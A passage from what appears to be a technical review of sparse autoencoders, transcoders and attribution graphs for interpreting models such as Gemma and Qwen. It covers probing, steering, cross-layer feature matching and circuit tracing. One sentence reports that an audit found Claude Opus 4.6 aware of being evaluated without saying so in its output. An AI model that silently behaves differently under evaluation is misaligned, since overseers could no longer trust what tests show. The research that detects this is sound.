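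The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options did not improve the final result on average, whether there were 2 training examples or 1,024, and whether positive examples made up 5% of the data or 95%. SAE classifiers were no better than ordinary ones when some training examples had the wrong label. SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

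The researchers' first results had been more favourable, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they call the later findings "substantially more negative". SAEs had also seemed useful for spotting errors in the datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from simpler methods. Together with the experiment on harmful requests, these findings are strong evidence that a probe is the better choice for detecting a concept when one already has examples of it.

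None of the three searches described earlier used a difference-in-means direction as a main comparison. Their results show that certain latents track a property and can change behaviour, but do not show that an SAE was needed to find them.

### Choosing better latents for steering

The case against SAEs for steering is less settled, because the results depend heavily on which latents researchers use. A latent that reliably detects a concept may have little effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue for selecting latents by their influence on the output, which they say closes most of the gap with simpler methods.

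Wang and colleagues proposed another way to select them. They amplify a latent and measure how much this changes the average log probability of the model's top $k$ next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Latents that change $C_k$ most, in either direction, are the best candidates. On Gemma 2 2B, the *AxBench* steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the criterion of Arad and colleagues, and 0.328 with selection by change in $C_k$. On the 9B model, the corresponding scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289.

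In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels as well. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs per forum that also passed a test of whether the latent influenced the output. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. Dropping the influence test made little difference, so accurate labels may account for most of the improvement. Sparser and denser dictionaries steered about equally well, which weakens the argument for choosing a low L0 for steering.

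Both studies dropped the latents that did poorly, along with their concepts. Their results therefore show that some latents steer well, but not that a user can find a suitable latent for a particular concept. *AxBench* instead required a result for every concept in its sample. Prompting is still the natural choice for someone who only wants to change what a model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage, most useful for checking that a latent's label is right.

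For that purpose, it helps to know in advance which latents will respond. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that how closely a latent's decoder direction is surrounded by similar ones partly predicts how hard one must push the latent to get a fixed effect, although the prediction is weaker in deep layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which also uses similar directions, reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and that adding related latents that have split off from the same concept can help.

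### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is already known. An auditor who wants to know what is biasing a model's decisions has no concept to start from, but a dictionary can supply candidates.

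The brackets in the harmful-request data are a small example of discovery. Nobody had trained a probe for brackets, but the SAE classifiers revealed the problem, and correcting it made the test of the linear probes fairer. However, Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. The argument for using SAEs for discovery is sound in principle, but SAEs need to be compared with alternatives, as they were for detection. For a dataset, the alternatives include reading a sample or searching it by meaning.

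This use doesn't require a complete dictionary, because a latent only has to suggest an idea that the researcher can then test with new examples, a probe and changes to the model.

### Looking beyond sparse dictionaries

Because of the failure to detect harmful requests and the other negative results, Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs. They no longer expected that a little more work would make models easy to interpret, and suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. They reasoned that a major advance should have produced clear successes against good baselines by then, but there were few. They planned to study other subjects, including how fine-tuning changes a model and how models reason at length.

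They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not abandon them. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, whose technical paper lists six of the eight people who signed the March report as authors. The release fits the earlier decision fairly well, since it gave other researchers dictionaries for investigating chat models and used Matryoshka training, which the March report had singled out as a promising improvement.

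Other methods describe activations in ordinary text without a dictionary. Munigety discusses one, the natural language autoencoder, which its developers have applied to three of Anthropic's Claude models. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, a second rebuilds the vector from that description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the activation variance in large models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed that the model was aware of being evaluated when its output did not mention it. But the descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the model's input, and further training did not make this less common. The method can describe concepts that no dictionary contains, but it produces a new description for each vector instead of a fixed list of latents that researchers can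 search, count and audit.

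## Following a feature through the layers

Gemma Scope's 26 narrowest residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer, have 425,984 latents in total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses all of them as possible circuit parts. The latents probably represent far fewer distinct features. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE separately, so nothing links a latent at layer 12 to the latent that captures the same feature at layer 13. A feature written into the residual stream early can stay there for many layers and appear as a separate latent in each layer's SAE, up to 26 times if it lasts from the first layer to the last.

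Removing these duplicates or following one concept through the model requires matching latents between layers. The available methods compare either the latents' directions or their activations.

### Matching by direction

The simplest method needs only the downloaded weights. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, take a latent's decoder direction $f$ and find the latent in another dictionary whose direction $d_k$ is most similar:

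$$j = \arg\max_k \; f \cdot d_k$$

All the directions have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Several latents can match the same one, which is useful when a general latent in one layer corresponds to several specific ones in another. Both dictionaries must describe the same space, but Gemma Scope's attention SAEs describe head outputs, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs.

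SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, also needs no text but pairs the latents one to one. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ of two whole dictionaries with the smallest total squared distance. For the decoder weights, this is

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \big\| \theta_i d_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)} d'_{\pi(i)} \big\|^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold and the primes mark the other layer. Without the thresholds, the best pairing would simply be the one with the highest total cosine similarity. Residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them, so multiplying by $\theta$ adds information about each latent's typical scale. This improved the matches.

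The one-to-one rule is a weakness because it gives every latent a partner, even if the other dictionary has no similar latent. When Laptev and colleagues used matches to predict layer 15's activations from layer 14's latents, plain cosine matching did better than one-to-one pairing.

### Matching by activation

Two latents that capture the same feature should be active on the same tokens. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. With 24,576 latents per layer, there are more than 6 billion pairs. The method doesn't depend on a feature keeping the same direction, but it takes far more computation than comparing directions and is unreliable for latents that are rarely active together.

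One chain of matches runs through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All its latents respond to the word "panic" or related ideas, although their automatic labels range from "Terms related to panic and anxiety" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Matching can also expose bad labels. A latent labelled as about padding and cushioning, which had a correlation of 0.99 with one in the next layer, turned out to respond to the words "pad" and "pads".

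Balcells and colleagues also measured how often one latent is active when another is, which can reveal latents that combine earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 latents were, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names, especially Estonian ones. This suggests that the Estonia latent combines the two, though neither duplicates it.

### Flow graphs

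Laptev and colleagues trace where a residual-stream latent comes from by comparing it with the latents in three dictionaries. These dictionaries cover the previous layer's residual stream, the same layer's MLP output and the same layer's attention output. The highest cosine similarities in the three dictionaries are the scores $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$, respectively.

| Earlier stream, $s^{(R)}$ | MLP or attention, $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ | Likely origin |
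|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over unchanged |
| high | high | carried over and modified |
| low | high | new at this layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

What counts as high depends on the layer. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a latent back to the start of the model.

One graph starts from a particle physics latent at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. In the first layers, the matched latents concern experiments and physics in general. The layer 7 latent matches the earlier residual stream weakly (0.3, with a latent about dark matter) but matches an MLP latent about datasets and measurement strongly (0.82). At layer 17, an MLP latent about gauge theories matches at 0.79 and the earlier residual stream at 0.48, and the later latents are more theoretical. Laptev and colleagues read both steps as an MLP modifying an existing feature. But the 0.3 match is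 weak enough that a new feature could equally begin at layer 7, in which case the graph treats two features as one.

The scores were tested by checking which of a latent's three matches were active on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, the most common result was that none were, which may mean that the matches were wrong or that the latents are active only sporadically. A latent's apparent origin could also differ between tokens, so a graph built from weights alone shows at most how the latent typically develops across layers.

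### How often the matches are right

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compared several matching methods on 100 latents for each pair of layers. A language model described both latents in each match from the tokens that activate them, then judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table shows the percentage of matches judged similar.

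| Layers | Cosine similarity | SAE Match | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, residual stream, 5 and 6 | 66% | 56% | 68% |
| The same, 5 and 11 | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| The same, 0 and 11 | 12% | 10% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output, 12 and 13 | 20% | 17% | 59% |
| The same, 12 and 25 | 10% | 7% | 34% |
| The same, 0 and 25 | 8% | 8% | 35% |

Their own method represents each latent by the tokens that activate it most. It takes the model's activation vectors at those tokens, all from the same layer, and measures how far one latent's set of vectors would have to move to become another's. This method does much better on Gemma, but the test is biased towards it because the descriptions also come from the activating tokens. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and ran the model, the methods gave almost the same loss.

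The low Gemma scores for cosine similarity may not apply to the residual stream, because they come from MLP outputs. An MLP output contains only what one layer adds, so there is less reason to expect the next layer's output to repeat it. In GPT-2's residual stream, cosine similarity works well for neighbouring layers and poorly for distant ones. Chaining short matches into a long one, as flow graphs do, did not help, and between layers 5 and 11 it lowered the share of similar pairs from 20% to 8%.

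Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream and had a language model compare the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents. Almost no matches in the early layers had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. When they followed features from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity faded gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. This is the most direct evidence of how long features persist in a model covered by one of the suites, though it depends on the quality of the labels.

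The researchers partly blame uneven sparsity for the failure in early layers. The SAEs they used for layers 0 to 4 had L0 values between 59 and 141, and choosing SAEs with more similar values improved the matching. However, L0 was steady from layer 5 onward, so uneven sparsity can't explain the poor results in layers 5 to 10. Paired latents in the early layers were still sometimes active together, which suggests that the labels missed some real matches.

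GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B seem to show opposite trends. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent in GPT-2 small as passed on if its correlation with one in the next layer was at least 0.95. More than half of the latents in each layer failed this test, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Laptev and colleagues found that later layers of Gemma 2 2B carried over more latents and created fewer new ones, with a broadly similar pattern in Llama Scope. The models, dictionaries and definitions of a match all differ between the studies, so there is no general rule yet about how persistence changes with depth.

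### When a latent has no match

A latent may have no match in the next layer because the feature is gone, the next dictionary missed it, or several latents now share it. Balcells and colleagues tested the second possibility by looking for the feature's direction in the next SAE's reconstruction error, where it should appear if that SAE had missed the feature. They found no sign of it. They suggest that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they have split or merged. The test can't rule out that the information is still there, because several latents could together reconstruct the old direction and leave nothing in the error.

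Low similarity can also mean that the model has computed something new. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports 38,125 cases in Pythia-160M where removing an MLP latent strongly changed a residual-stream latent at the same layer. In 88% of them, the affected latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both the MLP latent and the earlier residual-stream latent involved. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B with Gemma Scope 2, the figure was 54%. Cosine similarity is therefore better for finding copies of a feature than for finding its causes.

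### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids the matching problem. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. The same latent can then be active at any layer. The researchers expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

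That is mostly not what happened. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most activity was confined to one layer. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. Suppose a latent is active at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 8 on the rest. Over all tokens, the average layer is 5 and the variance is

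$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2-5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8-5)^2 = 9,$$

but on any one token it is zero. If the latent were equally active at both layers on every token, the variance would be 9 in both cases. In the trained SAEs, the single-token variance was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens, so they were much closer to the first case. These figures describe spread and don't give the number of layers in which a typical latent is active.

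This doesn't prove that features are short-lived, because a feature's direction may drift between layers, so that a different latent fits it better at each one. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with learned maps that translate each layer's vectors into the last layer's terms. Latents then spread over slightly more layers on a single token, but the overall result was the same. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B was also a poor substitute for the real activations, raising the loss by 1.48 and multiplying perplexity by more than four.

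In Gemma Scope 2's four-layer crosscoders, a single latent can have a different direction at each layer. McDougall and colleagues trained the crosscoders partly to recover features spread over several layers. But each latent has only one activation value per token for all its layers, so a crosscoder can't show a latent switching off between layers. This design builds in some of the persistence that Lawson and colleagues set out to measure.

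A third approach keeps separate dictionaries but trains them to fit together. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the latents at each layer to predict the active latents at the next, working backwards from the output. Across eight models, including Gemma 2 2B, latents in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than they did with other kinds of sparse dictionary. Kaneko and colleagues point out that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective. These dictionaries could make features easier to follow from layer to layer, but they are weak evidence that the model's own features persist, since training rewards latents that line up.

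### How many distinct features are there?

Any count of distinct features depends on how similar two latents must be to count as one. Suppose that three consecutive layers each have a latent for panic and a latent for courts. The panic latents have a similarity of 0.97 between the first two layers and 0.90 between the last two. For the court latents, the figures are 0.75 and 0.45. Each pair above the threshold merges two entries:

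| Threshold | Merged pairs | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 |

The same six latents can be counted as two, three or five features. Even a similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, since two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space rarely have a similarity above 0.1. But it may only mean that the two court latents share a component.

Researchers have set the threshold in different ways. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) instead added latents from a wider Gemma Scope SAE to a narrower one at the same layer. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.4 to everything in the narrower SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they added something new, while more similar latents tended to increase it. This test is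 more objective, but it compares two widths at one layer, and the 0.95 applies to correlations between activations, so neither threshold can replace the other.

Small differences in the match rate have a large effect over a whole model. Suppose that a share $p$ of the latents in each layer after the first match one in the layer before, with no two sharing a match. The 26 narrow SAEs for Gemma 2 2B would then contain

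$$16{,}384 \times \big(1 + 25(1-p)\big)$$

distinct features. That is about 344,000 if $p$ is 20%, 221,000 if it is 50%, and 98,000 if it is 80%. The match rates from GPT-2 small would put Gemma near the top of this range, but there is no good reason to assume that they carry over.

Merging along a chain can also join latents that are too dissimilar. If each step has a similarity of 0.9 and the changes are unrelated, the similarity after five steps is about $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Every step would pass a threshold of 0.7, but the first and last latents would fail it if compared directly. Comparing the two ends of each chain, as well as its neighbouring pairs, would catch this.

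Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the number of distinct features in a whole suite. A crosscoder's width isn't an estimate either, because its trainers choose it in advance. Anyone who needs a figure for their own list should calculate it at several thresholds and report the range, the similarity measure, and whether latents could share a match.

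## Tracing a computation with transcoders

Matching latents between layers can suggest that a feature persists, but it can't show what made the model compute the feature or what the model then did with it. Transcoders help answer both questions, usually through an attribution graph of a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the basic method, and Anthropic researchers extended it in *Circuit Tracing*.

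### From transcoders to a graph

Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. When the Anthropic team did this with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors can also build up from layer to layer.

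To study a single prompt, the team therefore makes a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier one) and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the residual stream, and hold both fixed.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

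The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. A latent's score before its threshold is therefore a sum of separate contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier latents and error terms, plus any bias. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For a source latent $s$ and a target latent $t$, it is

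$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ combines all the fixed linear paths between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. For a CLT, the formula adds up the contributions from every layer that the source writes to before the target's layer.

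Suppose a Texas latent has activation 3 and decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a later latent on the same token, which promotes "Austin", has encoder direction $(2, 0.5)$. Their dot product is $1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6$. If normalisation divides the stream by 4 before the second latent reads it, the edge is

$$3 \times \frac{1.6}{4} = 1.2.$$

If the other incoming edges add up to 0.8, the Austin latent's score is 2.0. This exceeds its threshold of 1.5, so the latent is active. It would not be active without the Texas latent.

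When the source is on an earlier token, its vector can reach the target only through attention heads. A head that gives that token an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies the vector by the head's matrices and halves the result. The graph includes this transfer, but not the reason the head attended to that token.

### How much the latents explain

Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. Two scores measure how often this happens. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. The weight of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total weight of all paths from it. If $\hat{A}$ holds the scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

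$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

For example, suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one latent, 30% directly from the prompt's tokens and 10% from error terms. The latent gets half of its own input from the tokens and half from error terms. The replacement score is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.6:

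$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} = 0.75$$

For one example prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a CLT, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over 100 prompts for four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B, with replacement scores of 0.58 to 0.62 and completeness scores of 0.89 to 0.90. Even in these fairly good graphs, around 40% of the influence on the output starts at error terms.

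### Pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. For one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, a threshold of 0.95 kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The default threshold of 0.8 kept 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a threshold of 0.7 kept 27 nodes and lowered it to 0.58.

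Pruning works best on dictionaries that are not too sparse. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have five to ten times as many active latents as the pruned graph needs. By that estimate, a graph with 10 to 20 latents per token would need a transcoder with about 100 active latents per token (its L0), which is the denser setting in Gemma Scope 2's every-layer grid.

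The last step before interpretation is to group latents with the same role into "supernodes". In one of the Anthropic team's examples, the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they form one supernode. The right grouping depends on the prompt, and the team found no automatic clustering method that covered every case.

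### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate their *circuit-tracer* library on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which takes two steps to complete. They loaded Gemma 2 2B with their CLT of 2.5 million latents. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability. It finds all the edges into a node with a single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

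After pruning the graph, the team labelled the latents by hand and found a Texas group between Dallas and Austin, although the prompt never mentions Texas. In the annotated graph that they link to, this group has six latents, all on the token "Dallas", at layers from 4 to 20. Other groups stand for "capital", "state" and naming a capital city. (The latents' index numbers are all below 16,384, so this graph probably comes from a narrower set of transcoders than the CLT that the paper describes.)

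To test the group of Texas latents, the researchers made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found the corresponding California latents. They then ran the Dallas prompt again and, in layers 16 to 21 only, multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. The prompt's wording differs slightly between the chart of these results and the text.

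This is good evidence that the latents carry the identity of the state, but the changes were very large, and there was no comparison with random latents. Lindsey and colleagues also found paths in their graph for this question that lead straight from Dallas to Austin, without the Texas step.

Per-layer transcoders can support the same kind of test. Using Gemma Scope's transcoders, Hanna and colleagues traced the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish. Gemma normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their usual values, the model continued in English.

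A graph is therefore a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. The Anthropic team checked how well graphs predict the results of such tests on its own 18-layer model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. The team also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

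### Connections across many prompts

An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so a map of the whole model would need connections that hold across prompts. The fixed dot product between one latent's decoder direction and a later latent's encoder direction is a natural way to measure them, but with millions of latents, many pairs have a large dot product by chance and are never active together, so those connections have no effect.

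*Circuit Tracing* therefore weights the dot product $V_{ij}$ by how strongly the two latents are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later latents, averaged over a large body of text. A pair that is never active together gets a weight of zero. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this weighting removed many unrelated connections, and more of the remaining ones made sense. But the measure can make a tiny dot product look important, and it handles inhibition badly, because a latent that switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it. It also covers only direct connections within a token, not those through attention.

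### Which kind of transcoder to use

A feature that persists through several layers makes a per-layer graph long and repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Anthropic team's per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represented them all with latents at layer 1. A shorter chain is easier to read and less likely to be broken by one dictionary missing the feature.

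McDougall and colleagues report the same advantage for Gemma Scope 2. They ranked the latents in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer than per-layer transcoders, and adding a linear skip connection reduced the number for both. The researchers say CLTs generally gave sparser graphs, but the published figure covers only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the 1B chat model.

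The broader comparison by Lindsey and colleagues found less benefit from skip connections. They trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small and scored them on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score, possibly because they also pass on errors from earlier layers. On a 1B Llama model, skip connections gave some advantage, but less than CLTs did.

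The two results don't directly conflict, since the models and measures differ. A graph may also need fewer latents simply because the shortcut bypasses them. The evidence for using skip connections in circuit tracing is weak until someone tests them on many Gemma 3 prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that fine-tuning transcoders on the model's predictions brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's but did not raise the replacement score. This counts against Karvonen's expectation that such fine-tuning would be most useful for circuit analysis.

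### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that training rewards a CLT for replacing a multi-step computation with a set of one-step shortcuts. These shortcuts make CLT graphs shorter but could also make them wrong.

Researchers built a small network with a known mechanism and four yes-or-no inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on this network reproduced every output without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, although the network needs its second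 layer to compute it.

The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. In Anthropic's training method, the penalty for an active latent depends on the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate latents would have a combined length of 4. The penalty in Gemma Scope 2 counts only active latents, so writing to more layers doesn't increase it. An early latent that is already active can therefore help reconstruct later layers with little or no added penalty.

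Gemma 2 2B shows signs of this. In Lange and colleagues' graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1 with a CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly across the layers with Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. When the model recited a well-known software licence, the CLT graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on other texts.

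The small network is convincing evidence that a CLT can skip a real step, but there are several replies to the wider argument:

- The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a CLT can memorise them all. A language model has far too many inputs for that, which may force a CLT to learn more of the real steps.
- Nobody knows how Gemma really recites the licence. It might have memorised the text, in which case the CLT would be right.
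- Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a network that computes absolute values to show that a transcoder can match an MLP's output by a different mechanism.
- Some merging of layers is the purpose of a CLT. If several layers only strengthen the same feature, one latent is a fair summary.

The Copenhagen example shows a limit of the last reply. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, an interaction that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph omits. The Anthropic team acknowledged that if this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful there.

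Cross-Layer TopK, a change to CLT training that Zhuo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, ranks a token's latents from all layers together and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. Layers that are hard to reconstruct can then have more active latents than easy ones. The table compares it with three other methods on Qwen3-8B, where L0 is the total across all 36 layers.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
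|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and a whole batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version used Gemma Scope 2's sparsity penalty. Its number of active latents never fell to the target of 360, and 41% of its latents were dead, compared with about 3% for Cross-Layer TopK.

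Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether their circuits were more faithful, and a higher replacement score doesn't show that they were. Skipping steps could even raise the score, because a path straight from the first layer to the output avoids the error terms in between. Training also still favors latents that write to many layers, since a latent takes one place in the ranking however many layers it writes to. Early layers still received more latents than their reconstruction error would suggest. More direct fixes would be to count a latent once for each layer it writes to, or to let it write only to the next few layers.

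For now, it is safest to trace an important prompt with both kinds of transcoder, which is possible with Gemma 2 2B. If an intermediate step appears only in the per-layer graph, changing the latents for that step in the original model can show whether the step matters.

### Having a language model annotate the graph

Labelling and grouping the latents in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for graphs of Gemma 2 2B built with Gemma Scope's transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes each latent from five activating texts and the tokens that the latent promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one of about 585.

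The automatic groups of latents were compared with human groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first test, another language model was given a description of a group and had to pick out its one member from ten latents. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. In the second test, the model had to identify the texts that activate members of the group, and its accuracy was about 82% for both kinds. For random groups, its accuracy was 22% in the first test and 55% in the second.

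These scores show that the automatic groups are coherent, but not that they explain the computation better than the human groups do. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups. People may group latents by their role in the prompt, as with the words for "digital", and a general description can miss that role.

A stronger test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Setting those groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. Zeroing and doubling are much milder interventions than those in the original Dallas demonstration, so the results are better evidence that Gemma uses the intermediate step. However, GPT-5 mini was also given the question and Gemma's top three answers, so it could easily have inferred which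 place to look for.

The method is less reliable when the steps are not obvious from the descriptions. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores each latent's layer and token and the edges between latents, all of which a human annotator would use.

Tracing takes little compute, so researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another model choose 10 for them to read, and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many latents for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Gemma may have been preparing to name a river, but the latents might reflect only the fact that "North Fork" is a common start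 to a river's name. The researchers report no intervention on this prompt.

### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They used open per-layer transcoders to test five Qwen 3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, against this standard.

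One set of prompts included "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The model needs some information about the upcoming noun to choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the 14B model's graph for this prompt, latents for "accountant" activate latents that raise the probability of "an".

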